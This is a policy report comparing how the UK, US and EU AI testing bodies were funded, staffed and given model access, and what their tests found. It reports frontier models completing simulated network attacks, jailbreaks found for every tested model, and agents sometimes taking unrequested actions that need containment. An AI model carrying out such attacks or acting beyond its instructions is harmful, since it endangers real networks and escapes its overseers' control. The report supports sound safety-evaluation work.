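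The companies may also be unable to keep their promises. Another American order like the one that took two Anthropic models offline in June 2026 could cut off a British lab in the middle of its work. The government could reduce this risk by paying for models from several suppliers and keeping some work on models that the lab can run on its own computers, though these models may be less capable.

### The rising cost of testing

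In a July 2026 briefing on cyber risk, the AI Security Institute warned that cheap tests, which limit how much computing a model can use, can make the model look less dangerous than it is, according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). An AI agent trying to break into a computer system may need many steps and failed attempts. Testers who can only afford a short run stop the agent early and record a failure, even though it might have succeeded for an attacker who could pay for a longer run.

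The institute therefore wanted people to read every estimate of cyber risk together with the computing budget behind it. Otherwise, it argued, developers and policymakers could misjudge a model's risk, its economic value and whether to release it. It also warned that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive". The institute had an interest in saying so because it depends on the Treasury for its budget, but the reasoning is sound, since a longer run can reveal abilities that a shorter one misses.

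Testing costs are likely to rise as models improve, because testers looking for the point where a model fails must let it run for longer as it becomes able to complete longer tasks. Falling computing prices could offset some of this, but a budget fixed at £60 million a year until 2030 left little room for higher costs if prices did not fall fast enough. National supercomputers help only with models that the institute can run itself. For a model that stays on its developer's servers, the institute has to buy the computing or accept it for free from the developer, which can then limit how thorough the test is.

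Developers have far more money for this work than governments do. Anthropic's operating expenses were more than $12 billion in 2025, according to CNA, so the institute's budget for 2025/26 would have covered them for less than three days. The institute does not need to match that spending, because it only has to test models. But it must choose between testing many models briefly and testing a few at length, and according to its own evidence, brief tests are more likely to miss a dangerous ability. The American center faces the same choice with about a ninth of the institute's budget, or about a sixth if the loan is included.

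## How the units hired technical staff

The UK institute grew from one frontier AI researcher in April 2023 to more than 100 technical staff by November 2026. The US center stayed smaller, with less than a third of the UK institute's staff in July 2026, according to Transformer. In the Frontier AI Taskforce's second progress report, from October 2023, Hogarth wrote that his team's hardest challenge had been persuading leading AI researchers to join the government.

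### The British headcount

In this table, "technical staff" means researchers and engineers, and excludes the institute's policy, operations and strategy teams. The last column gives the team's combined years of experience in frontier AI, which is the measure Hogarth used at first.

| Date | Technical staff | Combined years of experience |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | 1 | 3 |
| 7 September 2023 | Not stated | Over 50 |
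| Autumn 2023 | 14 | Not stated |
| 30 October 2023 | Not stated | 150 |
| Early 2024 | 23 | 168 |
| May 2024 | Over 30 | Not stated |
| End of 2024 | Unknown (target: 50 to 60) | Unknown |
| November 2026 | Over 100 | Not stated |

The figure of 14 comes from DSIT's undated answer to a member of Parliament, in Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology*. In that answer, DSIT called the unit the Frontier AI Taskforce, a name it had only from 7 September to 2 November 2023.

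In February 2024, Hogarth had 23 technical researchers at the AI Safety Institute and wanted 50 to 60 by the end of the year. It is unclear whether the institute reached that target. Its review of its first year, published in November 2024, gave no headcount, and neither did TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) two months later. Beaumont (2025), then the institute's director, wrote in *Our 2025 year in review* that the team had grown but did not say by how much.

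The institute grew from just over 30 technical staff in May 2024 to over 100 about thirty months later, a net gain of a little more than two people a month. At that pace it would have had about 47 at the end of 2024, slightly below the target. But both figures are minimums, and the institute may have passed 100 long before November 2026, in which case it grew faster and could have met the target. The figure of 100 comes from the AI Security Institute's *About* page, which can be out of date. The page still placed the institute in DSIT four months after ministers had disbanded the department.

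Reporters have sometimes confused technical staff with total staff. BusinessCloud wrote that the AI Safety Institute had 30 staff in an article on its plans for a San Francisco office, but the institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024) counted over 30 technical researchers alone. A New York Times story that The Star republished in May 2026 gave a total of "roughly 100 employees", but the total must have been higher if the institute had about 100 technical staff by then.

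### Years of collective experience

In September 2023 Hogarth claimed an "order-of-magnitude" increase in capacity after 11 weeks, and seven weeks later he said he had tripled the research team's capacity. Both times, he measured capacity by adding up everyone's years of experience.

Readers cannot work out a team's size from its combined years of experience. The 14 researchers DSIT reported averaged under four years' experience each if they were the September team, or almost 11 if they were the late October team. By early 2024 the average was about seven.

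The sum also may not distinguish part-time from full-time staff. Yarin Gal, a machine learning researcher at Oxford, became a research director while keeping his university post, and Hogarth did not explain whether he counted all the experience of people in such arrangements. A professor who comes in one day a week could add more years to the sum than three full-time engineers, although the engineers would probably run more tests. Because Hogarth counted only experience in frontier AI, a microbiologist who designed tests for dangerous biological knowledge might have added nothing.

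The measure had some merit in 2023, because the government was short of people who had worked on frontier systems and a plain headcount would have made ten beginners look better than five experts. But it became less flattering as growth slowed. The total rose by about 100 years in the seven weeks before the Bletchley summit, but by only 18 from November to January, when Hogarth was consolidating the team and two senior researchers were stepping back. In May 2024 he reported the number of researchers instead.

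### Pay in government and in the companies

Britain's AI Security Institute pays technical staff well above ordinary civil service scales. Its September 2026 job advertisement, *Misuse Red Team*, offered £65,000 to £145,000 to researchers and engineers who try to break the safeguards on AI models. This includes a base salary and a technical allowance, which employees can spend as they like. At the top level the allowance is £70,395, almost as much as the base. The institute said it was paying outside the civil service's usual framework for digital specialists because the job required deep expertise.

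An older advertisement, Tech Nation's *Cyber Security researcher*, offered the same totals with lower base salaries:

| Level | Total pay in both advertisements | Base salary, older advertisement | Base salary, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | £65,000 to £75,000 | £35,720 | £39,850 |
| 4 | £85,000 to £95,000 | £42,495 | £47,355 |
| 5 | £105,000 to £115,000 | £55,805 | £61,620 |
| 6 | £125,000 to £135,000 | £68,770 | £74,605 |
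| 7 | £145,000 | £68,770 | £74,605 |

The institute had therefore raised base salaries and cut allowances by the same amounts. Staff gained only through their pensions, because the employer contributes 28.97 percent of base salary. At the top level, this contribution rose by about £1,700 a year. The total of salary and allowance stayed the same, so inflation reduced its value.

AI companies pay far more than the institute. Many of its staff had given up multimillion-dollar packages to work there, according to the New York Times story. A $2 million package equals about ten years of the institute's top salary of roughly $195,000, though companies often spread such packages over several years and pay part of them in shares. Jade Leung took a big pay cut when she left OpenAI for the institute in October 2023 (Perrigo, 2024, *Jade Leung*). The £145,000 limit doesn't apply to senior leaders, so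 the institute has a little more room to negotiate with the people who are hardest to recruit.

### Recruiting without matching company pay

In October 2023, Hogarth wrote, "We can't compete on compensation, but we can compete on mission." He was offering researchers the chance to join the first team inside a G7 government that could evaluate the risks of frontier models.

Hogarth also recruited through well-known researchers. When he began hiring in July 2023, one candidate doubted that Hogarth would ever recruit someone like Geoffrey Irving, who had led safety teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. In February 2024 Hogarth announced that Irving was joining, and invited anyone who wanted to work with Irving and three other named leaders to apply. Irving then made the case for joining to other technical people in a post called *Why I joined AISI*. On a trip to the San Francisco area, Hogarth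 learned that AI researchers friendly to the task force had been telling their contacts to join it.

Irving (2026) recalls in *Reflections on AISI* that he left DeepMind in December 2023 to join the institute but started in April 2024, after travelling with his family. Counting him from the February announcement would have overstated the government's staff for two months.

Hogarth thought the companies attracted researchers with prestige and the chance to learn as well as pay, and he wanted to give researchers in government the same resources they would find at Anthropic, DeepMind or OpenAI. By 2026 the institute was promising applicants ample computing power, access to several models before release, and freedom to pursue research "without product pressure". Irving had told TIME in January 2025 that some experiments were possible only inside the companies, at least with the access the institute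 then had. But he later wrote that he had underestimated how much useful safety research could happen outside the companies, which tended to pursue a narrow range of approaches.

The task force also used people it did not employ. The Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, lent it both of its founders on secondment. Other partners, such as the security firm Trail of Bits, supplied specialist skills, and by February 2024 the institute had more than 20 partner organisations. This help let the institute start work on tests before it had a full team, but borrowed staff take much of what they have learned with them when they leave.

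The AI Security Institute can hire people of almost any nationality for technical jobs and sponsor their visas, according to its *Careers* page, but its other staff must meet the civil service's nationality rules. Xander Davies, a 25-year-old American who studied at Harvard, leads a red team there. Security vetting is a greater obstacle for foreign hires. The middle levels of clearance usually require at least two years of recent residence in the UK, and the highest usually requires ten or more. A researcher who moves from California can start work, but may wait years for access to the most sensitive material.

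In May 2024 the institute also announced a San Francisco office to hire local researchers and make it easier to work with the American institute. It's unclear how many people the office hired. In November 2026 the institute's careers page gave workplaces in London and six other British towns and cities and did not mention San Francisco. The page also listed no open technical jobs, a few weeks after the chancellor had promised the institute another £120 million.

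### Hiring at the US center

Much less is known about the size of the US center. If the British institute had about 100 employees in total in mid-2026, as the New York Times reported, the US center had no more than 33, based on Transformer's ratio. If the British total was higher, the US center may have been somewhat larger. How it grew from 2023 onward is unclear.

The center was small, but Transformer judged that it had some of the strongest technical talent in Washington. Its early technical hires included Paul Christiano, its head of AI safety, who had run the language model alignment team at OpenAI and co-founded the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit.

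The government can grant federal agencies direct-hire authority for hard-to-fill jobs, which lets them skip some of the usual steps for ranking candidates. This speeds up hiring but doesn't raise the salary cap. Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, agencies can also borrow people from universities and some non-profits, who can keep their existing salaries. The act does not cover employees of private AI companies, where most people with experience of frontier models work. It is unclear how much the center has used either power.

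When Kratsios proposed "tours of duty" in July 2026, he said it was hard to recruit people into government and even harder to recruit testing experts, who could easily earn more in the private sector, FedScoop reported. Some of the British institute's staff use the same phrase for their time there. A researcher may accept low pay for two years more readily than for a whole career. But if 100 technical staff each stayed for two years, their employer would have to hire about 50 people a year to stay the same size. It would also lose people soon after they had learned how to work with intelligence agencies and ministers.

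Political uncertainty made the American offer less attractive. In January 2025 TIME suggested that stability might be the British institute's unique selling point, because researchers there could avoid the conflicts of interest in industry and the politics of Washington. Transformer wrote that a law establishing the American center would help it attract talent. The White House quickly removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, as the center's director, which probably discouraged other people at AI companies from applying.

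### Who left the British institute

Rajkumar, the government's first frontier AI researcher, left the civil service in August 2024, according to UKTN's *AI Safety Institute co-creator leaves civil service* (2024). Hogarth put his service at 16 months, while UKTN put it at two years, including his work for DSIT's predecessor. David Krueger, a Cambridge academic who helped set up the task force, had already returned to academia after six months. Rumman Chowdhury, whom Hogarth had announced as a research director in October 2023, had given up that role by February 2024 to focus on other projects.

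The AI Safety Institute's *AISI Team* page listed six leaders when Ollie Ilott was director. By November 2026 Ilott, Irving and Gal had left their posts. Hogarth, Leung and the research director, Chris Summerfield, were still there, and Leung had become vice-chair. Six leaders are too few to show how long ordinary researchers stay.

Irving's account of his departure is mostly encouraging for the institute. He called the job his favorite to date and left for family reasons, to return to the San Francisco area and start a non-profit for alignment research. He remained an adviser. He also thought working in government had become easier, because officials who get results by doing things differently tend to get more freedom. The institute could still recruit from companies, and by November 2026 its research directors included Pawan Mudigonda, who had worked at Google DeepMind.

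### Conflicts of interest

Staff hired from AI companies know how developers build and protect their models. They may also own shares in the companies they test, have friends there, or hope to go back.

Hogarth, an early investor in Anthropic, sold his stake after he joined the task force. The company was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023 and could soon be worth $900 billion, according to the New York Times story. Later funding rounds would have diluted his share, but he still gave up a potentially very large gain. Few researchers could afford to do the same, and a rule requiring it might deter people who hold shares in AI companies.

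DSIT published *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests* under a code of conduct for board members of public bodies. The document dates his appointment to 12 June 2023, six days before the government announced it. Ordinary researchers came under the department's general policy on conflicts of interest. When they leave, the government can attach conditions to their next job under its business appointment rules. Strict conditions would make it harder for testers to go straight to a company whose models they had examined, but would also make a two-year government post less appealing.

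People have also moved from government to the companies. Matt Clifford, now at Anthropic, was vice-chair of the Frontier AI Taskforce's advisory board in 2023, according to the taskforce's announcement. He was not one of its testers, but he knew its plans and its people.

Even testers who had never worked in industry would have a reason to be tactful, because the institute depends on the companies for access. "We want to preserve our relationships with labs," Irving told TIME, adding that this was hard to avoid in a purely voluntary system. The institute has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested, and in 2026 Davies's team got hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours, so its findings do not look especially lenient. But it keeps much of its research private, so outsiders cannot check whether it is equally blunt about everything it finds. Hiring only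 people without industry ties would reduce some conflicts of interest but exclude many of those who understand the models best.

### Could other governments hire from the same pool?

The pool of technical candidates was small in 2023. Christiano sat on the British task force's advisory board before he worked for the American center. The task force's first researchers had experience at DeepMind, Microsoft and a few research groups, including Redwood Research and the Center for AI Safety, which also became partners of the task force. A government that starts later has to compete for staff with the British institute as well as the companies, and it can't offer the chance to build the first team of its kind.

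Britain's hiring still left technical staff for other governments to recruit. Its institute also hires junior researchers, and Irving recommends it to people early in their careers because experienced scientists will mentor them. Some of its staff came from universities and intelligence agencies, and other governments can recruit from their own. A new unit can also use the institute's free testing software, Inspect, so it needs fewer engineers to get started. Governments can share staff too, and in May 2024 Britain and Canada agreed to create secondment routes between their institutes.

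Senior researchers who can choose what to study and attract others are probably the hardest to find. When Irving left, he publicly appealed for experienced people to do his job, even though the institute had spent more than two years building a reputation. A country without such a reputation may have to settle for part of a senior researcher's time at first, as Britain did with Gal.

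## How the units gained access to models and began testing them

Both units published their first test results about a year after their governments decided to create them. Anyone can test a model that is already on sale, but a government needs the developer's help to test one before release. Developers have given that help voluntarily and can withdraw it.

### What developers agreed to give

At the Bletchley summit in November 2023, nine leading AI companies agreed to work with governments to test their next models before and after release, according to Hogarth's *third progress report* (2024). The agreement went further than the early access some developers had promised the British task force in June, but neither was legally binding.

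The US center signed its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, on 29 August 2024. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) described these memoranda of understanding as not legally binding. Each company would give the center access to major new models before and after release and work with it on ways to evaluate and reduce risks. NIST announced that, in return, the center planned to suggest safety improvements to the companies, in close collaboration with the British institute.

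On 5 May 2026 the center added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. It had also renegotiated the older agreements to fit the Trump administration's priorities. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Developers often gave it versions with weakened or missing safeguards, because refusals can prevent testers from seeing what a model can do. The new agreements allowed tests on classified systems. Specialists from other agencies could contribute through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of government experts on AI and national security that the center convenes.

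Later that month the Commerce Department removed a section of its website about the new agreements without explanation, Transformer reported. The agreements seem to have survived. In August the White House finalized a framework, also voluntary, for testing the hacking abilities of advanced American models (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*).

### How access can end

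Developers decide model by model whether to share access, and their own governments can influence the decision. The White House's Office of the National Cyber Director made the September 2026 request to keep new models from the British institute, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. A senior American official said the White House wanted to review the models and secure US systems before partners saw them. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that his staff still had early access to some leading models and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

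The Trump administration then reversed its request, according to a Telegraph report of 11 October cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days. Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 is the only model that the institute is known to have missed, so the direct effect was probably small. Even so, The Indian Express reported that Narayan, the AI minister, said a country using someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

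A developer can also limit access without refusing it. It can hand over a model only a few days before release, leave the safeguards on, or supply an early version weaker than the one customers will get.

### What testers need besides a model

Testers need computing power, software, a secure place to work and people who know the subject. The British institute shares the AI Research Resource, the UK's national supercomputers for AI research, with academics. The US center rents much of what it needs. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that the center used advanced chips in the cloud to test the Chinese model. For models that developers keep on their own servers, such as Claude, the testers send their questions to a cloud service and study the answers.

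The British institute wrote its own testing software, Inspect, which runs a set of tasks on a model and scores the results. In May 2024 it made Inspect free for anyone to use. Several other national institutes have adopted it, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, and the US center uses it too. In one case the center rebuilt a university's hacking test in Inspect so that it could run the test under conditions it chose. Shared software makes results easier to compare across countries, but an error in it could affect several governments' results at once.

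Secure handling partly means keeping test questions secret. Models can learn the answers to widely distributed tests, so a government needs some questions that no model has seen, as Max Fenkell of the data company Scale AI explained (FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*). Secure handling also means containing the models, because AI agents sometimes take actions that nobody asked for, and a model trying to break into a practice network could attack a real one. In autumn 2026, the US center and two American security agencies issued ten voluntary practices for such incidents, based partly on the center's experience running secure tests (ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*). They include confirming that an agent is contained before letting it resume work.

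Good tests also require experts in chemistry, biology or hacking, and few units employ enough of them. The US center worked with Scale AI on DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could serve good or bad purposes. Experts selected the questions, and reviewers with doctorates checked them. The partners announced their collaboration in February 2025 and published DualChem, their first joint test, in autumn 2026. A unit that commissions a test only after a danger becomes obvious may therefore wait a long time for the results.

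### The first results

The British AI Safety Institute published no findings from its earliest tests of unreleased models. Its first technical results, in May 2024, came from tests of publicly available models on hacking, chemistry and biology, safeguards, and the ability to act autonomously. The models could provide knowledge that would help someone do harm in some areas but struggled in others. The institute also reported that even basic "jailbreaks", prompts designed to get around safeguards, worked on them.

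The US center's first published results came from joint work with the British institute. They published results for an updated version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November 2024 and for OpenAI's o1 in December. They had tested both models before release.

| Milestone | UK, from 24 April 2023 | US, from 1 November 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| First promise of access to the unit | By 18 June 2023: 55 days | 29 August 2024: 302 days |
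| Testing of an unreleased model | By 5 February 2024: 287 days | By October 2024: less than a year |
| First published test results | May 2024: about 13 months | November 2024: 12 to 13 months |

Britain's first results came about six and a half months after DSIT founded the permanent institute in November 2023. Counting from that date leaves out the task force's work, including most of its early hiring.

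The two units took almost the same time to reach their first publication, but they spent it differently. The British task force got its promise of access quickly and then needed months to build a team that could use it. The American center waited ten months for an agreement and published its first results about three months later. By then it had a more experienced partner and free British software, so a country starting alone should not expect to work as quickly.

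The comparison also favors the UK, because its May results covered models that were already public. Its first published results from pre-release testing seem to have come from the joint test in November 2024, about 19 months after ministers funded the task force.

### A simulated attack on a company

The British institute first tested models' hacking ability with public "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model must find a hidden piece of text by breaking into a computer system. According to *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025), these exercises were too simple and unrealistic for advanced models and rarely included the monitoring a real attacker would face. The institute therefore began to build cyber ranges, which are simulated networks of many computers.

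One of AISI's tests, "The Last Ones", simulates a 32-step attack on a company's network, from exploring the network to taking it over completely. The institute estimated that a human expert would need 20 hours. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. The model was still making progress near that limit, so more tokens would probably have helped.

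Mythos Preview failed on the institute's other range, "Cooling Tower", which tested attacks on industrial equipment. It got stuck in the ordinary office computers before reaching the industrial equipment, so the failure revealed little about whether it could attack the equipment itself.

A month later the institute tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10 (AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026)). OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10. With so few attempts, Mythos Preview's rise from three to six could be luck, though the newer version's success on "Cooling Tower" suggests that it was better. Epoch AI, a research organization, found that some people had underrated Mythos Preview because they were looking at results for the early version. A government test can become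 outdated even when the developer hasn't announced a new model.

Both ranges were easier than a well-run company's network. The model started with access to the network, no one tried to stop it, and there was no penalty for setting off alarms. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, poorly defended companies, but could not say whether it would succeed against good defenses.

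The institute then built a harder range, "Zero Energy", with the American security company SpecterOps. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its design. The range had antivirus-style protection on its computers, encrypted or signed internal traffic and no deliberately planted route for an attacker. The models' only goal was to obtain an administrator's scrambled password from the research department, and they had to work out how. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra typically took about 15 hours. The models also ran experiments and built their own tools, which the institute had not seen in its earlier ranges.

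The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reported that the institute spent five months building the range, and that a model solved it the first time the institute used it. But OpenAI's safeguards were off, no human security team was watching, and one of the standard Windows protections did not work in the simulation. The testers had also misconfigured a router, which let the models reach protected computers more easily than intended. Peter Haigh, a senior NCSC official, cautioned that the test didn't prove that AI could reliably break into any well-defended organization. The institute described its findings as a lower bound on the models' abilities, since better tools or a human helper could make them more effective.

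### American tests of Chinese models

Several Chinese companies publish their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, so the US center, CAISI, can test these models without an agreement. It evaluated models from DeepSeek in September 2025. In November it evaluated Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking and found that it was the most capable model from a Chinese company when it was released.

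CAISI's most recent published assessment covers GLM-5.2, which the Beijing company Z.ai released on 16 June 2026. The center finished its work 22 days later and published it on 17 July (CAISI, 2026). In June, the administration had reportedly stopped the center from publishing assessments, so it must have made an exception or enforced the halt only later.

The center downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own cloud servers. It first reproduced some of Z.ai's published scores to check that it was running the model correctly. It then compared GLM-5.2 with American models on tests of hacking, programming, science and mathematics. It concluded that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model at its release, and was similar in overall ability to GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released about six months earlier. In hacking, the model matched Claude Opus 4.6, which was about four months old.

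| Test | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploiting flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser | 21.4% | 40.7% | 57.2% |
| Rewriting programs in another language | 41.7% | 78.0% | 80.1% |
| Graduate-level science questions | 91.4% | 95.5% | 92.9% |

The gap was small on science questions and large on practical work. Z.ai had claimed that its model's coding ability was between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but the center found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on a private programming test. This illustrates why governments wanted their own testers, since a model cannot have been trained on questions its developer has never seen.

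GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious hacking requests, but it never refused when the center asked it to do the technical work of exploiting a flaw. Anyone who runs the model on their own computers can also remove its safeguards.

Britain's AISI tested GLM-5.2 and another Chinese model on hacking and found that they performed like leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. This fits the American estimate, which makes both more credible. But the American comparison still depended on cooperation from American developers, because the center tested their models with some safeguards switched off, an option ordinary customers don't have.

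### What changed because of the tests

Developers have fixed weaknesses that the British institute found, and some have credited it in their system cards, the documents that companies publish about a new model's abilities and risks. The two recent cards that Transformer examined did not mention the US center, even though it had completed more than 40 evaluations, but two cards are a small sample.

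By the time of its first public report on trends, the British institute had tested more than 30 models and, for every one, found a jailbreak that worked across many kinds of harmful request. When it compared two models released six months apart, its experts needed about 40 times as much effort to get past the newer model's safeguards against biological misuse than the older one's (AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*). The institute works with developers on safeguards, so it may deserve part of the credit for the improvement. It is impossible to say how much, because the institute did not name the two models and developers have their own reasons to prevent misuse.

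There is no clear public case of a developer delaying or canceling a release because of a result from either institute. The US government did delay GPT-5.6 before approving it, but according to Transformer, the center had only a minor role in that decision, as it did with Mythos and Fable. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra about two weeks before the British institute published its "Zero Energy" results. OpenAI said the institute had tested a pre-release version and that the model launched with stricter safeguards against dangerous hacking requests, according to TRT Haber's Turkish report *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. It is unclear whether the test led to those safeguards.

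The tests have had a more visible effect on the British government. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, received the "Zero Energy" results before he called for a clear line to keep people in control of AI. When the institute published the results, the NCSC told organizations to reassess their defenses urgently and warned that risk assessments from 2025 or earlier were probably out of date. These events came three and a half years after ministers funded the task force, though any earlier effects may have stayed private.

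### Would legal powers work better?

Critics of voluntary testing point out that a developer can refuse to share a model or ignore the test results. Companies with the most to hide would have the most reason to refuse. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Transformer that the US should be able to do what the British institute does, since the leading developers are American. But the British institute also relies on voluntary cooperation.

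Supporters of voluntary access argue that it arrives sooner than access required by law. British testers were examining unreleased models before a new law would probably have passed, and a regulator would then have needed time to hire staff. Legislators would also have been writing rules for tests that hardly existed. In 2024 the AI Safety Institute defended the government's decision to wait, arguing that premature or overly broad regulation could damage innovation. Voluntary cooperation can also give testers more than legislators would think to require, such as a version of the model without safeguards.

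This is a good argument for how Britain started in 2023, but it is much weaker in late 2026. Ministers have since had more than enough time to pass a law, and the institute now knows what access it needs. A British law would still have limits, because if the British government ordered Anthropic to hand over a model and the US government forbade it, the company would probably obey the US government. The US could bind its own developers far more effectively. Both governments can continue voluntary testing while they write a law.

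## What other governments built

The European Union gave its AI Office legal duties and powers while the office was still recruiting, whereas the UK and the US recruited first. Most other governments started smaller institutes with no power over developers, and some gave an existing research body a new role.

### The EU AI Office

The European Commission, the EU's executive, created the AI Office on 24 January 2024. EU legislators had reached a political agreement on the AI Act in December 2023 but had not yet formally adopted it. The Act regulates many uses of AI and sets duties for companies that develop general-purpose models. The *Commission Decision of 24 January 2024 establishing the European Artificial Intelligence Office* (2024) took effect on 21 February "as a matter of urgency", so that preparations could start before the Act was law.

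The Commission placed the office inside DG CONNECT, its department for digital policy. It told the office to develop tests for general-purpose models, investigate breaches of the Act, prepare guidelines and coordinate with national regulators. The office also had to promote the use of AI in Europe, a job the UK had taken away from its own testers two months earlier.

The founding decision provided little new money for staff. Officials had to come from within DG CONNECT, and the Commission paid for other staff by moving funds within the existing Digital Europe Programme. Transformer put the office's budget at €46.5 million, less than half of the British task force's initial £100 million. The period covered by the €46.5 million is unclear, so these figures can't be used to compare the two units' annual budgets.

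### Staff numbers

Kroet (2024) reported for Euronews that in May 2024 the Commission planned an AI office of 140 people and still had to recruit about 80 of them. The rest came from an existing AI unit. The Law Society of Ireland's *EU's AI office to employ more than 140* (2024) reported that the office would have 140 staff when it began work on 16 June, but this would have meant hiring about 80 people in 18 days.

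| Date | Whole office | Staff working on the AI Act or AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | About 60 (target: 140) | Not stated |
| December 2024 | About 85 | About 30 on the AI Act |
| Autumn 2025 | More than 125 | Not stated |
| First half of 2026 | More than 140 | Over 40 in the AI safety unit |
| July 2026 | 145 | 38 in AI safety, 34 in regulation and compliance |

The December 2024 figures come from *Getting serious about AI rules* (Voss, 2024), in which Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, called the office "massively understaffed". He wanted more than 200 people working on the rules in 2025. The autumn 2025 figures come from Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, and the July 2026 figures come from a Commission official quoted in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026).

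The office therefore took about two years to reach its original target. Between December 2024 and July 2026 it grew by about three people a month. But half of its staff worked in the other four units, which cover areas such as robotics, health and support for innovation, so counting all 145 people would overstate its technical AI safety capacity.

Published figures for the AI safety unit differ slightly. Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told the European Parliament that the unit had over 40 staff, most with technical backgrounds. Stan (2026) gave a figure of 36 in late July, in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. People may have left in the meantime, or the two counts may have treated contractors and vacancies differently. By either count,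 the unit was less than half the size of the British institute's technical team, which had about 90 people in August 2025.

Transformer took that number from the British institute, which put its total staff at about 250. The New York Times figure of roughly 100 employees in 2026 was therefore probably a count of technical staff. Because the British total was about 250, the US center could have had as many as 80 people in July 2026, rather than 33, and still been less than a third of the British institute's size.

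### Promised posts

The Commission has repeatedly announced plans to expand the AI Office. In November 2025 it wanted another 53 people, according to Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU’s AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations*. They would handle additional enforcement that the Commission was proposing to move from national regulators to the office. By July 2026 the Commission was proposing 38 additional staff.

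Hiring those 38 people depended on the EU's 2027 budget, although AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) described them as part of an expansion already under way. The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026), the official call for applicants, estimated that there would be about 40 jobs during 2027 and reserved the right to postpone or cancel the recruitment. None of these people could have been at work when the new powers began in August 2026. The Commission was also looking for lawyers, paralegals and operations staff, not only testers.

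### Pay and recruitment

Job advertisements for the AI Office in 2025 offered between $55,000 and $120,000, according to Transformer. The British institute's technical staff could earn up to about $195,000, although the difference in take-home pay is smaller because EU staff pay very little tax. András Baneth, a consultant who specializes in EU staffing, told Transformer that the EU's rigid pay scales left little room to attract people from companies.

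The Commission's hiring rules may be a greater obstacle than its pay. Applicants must be EU citizens, speak two EU languages and pass a general selection test for contract staff. Hiring can also be slow. For the 2026 call, candidates had to register in a central database and send a separate form by 8 September. Whenever a post opened, DG CONNECT would search the forms for the best matches and might invite those people to take the test or attend an interview. Passing the test did not guarantee a job. Since the posts would open throughout 2027, someone who applied on the last day could wait four to sixteen months. Successful candidates would get a one-year contract, which the Commission could extend to a total of six years.

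Risto Uuk, who leads EU policy and research at the Future of Life Institute, told Transformer that some candidates had taken other jobs while they waited. There is also informal pressure to balance the staff among the EU's 27 nationalities. Siddhi Pal of Interface, a European research group, thought a faster hiring process would still be limited by the small number of European AI experts, many of whom had moved to the US or preferred cities such as London and Paris to Brussels. The British institute has looser nationality rules, so it can hire these Europeans too.

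The office still attracted some strong researchers. The first person in the AI safety unit was Jan Brauner, who had worked at Oxford and the research organization RAND. Simon Möller came from Google, and Friederike Grosse-Holz came from the British institute. At least two people left the office in 2025.

Senior posts took longer to fill. In autumn 2025 the safety unit had no head, although the duties of general-purpose model developers had applied since 2 August. Applications for the post of lead scientific adviser closed in December 2024. About nineteen months later, a few days before enforcement began, the European Commission announced the appointment of Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist (*Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026).

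### Outside testers and scientists

The office decided to buy part of its technical expertise. In 2025 it offered contracts worth €9.08 million for help in assessing the risks of general-purpose models, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*. Five of the six contracts each covered one kind of risk:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons (CBRN)
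- cyberattacks
- loss of control over AI systems
- harmful manipulation
- wider harms to society

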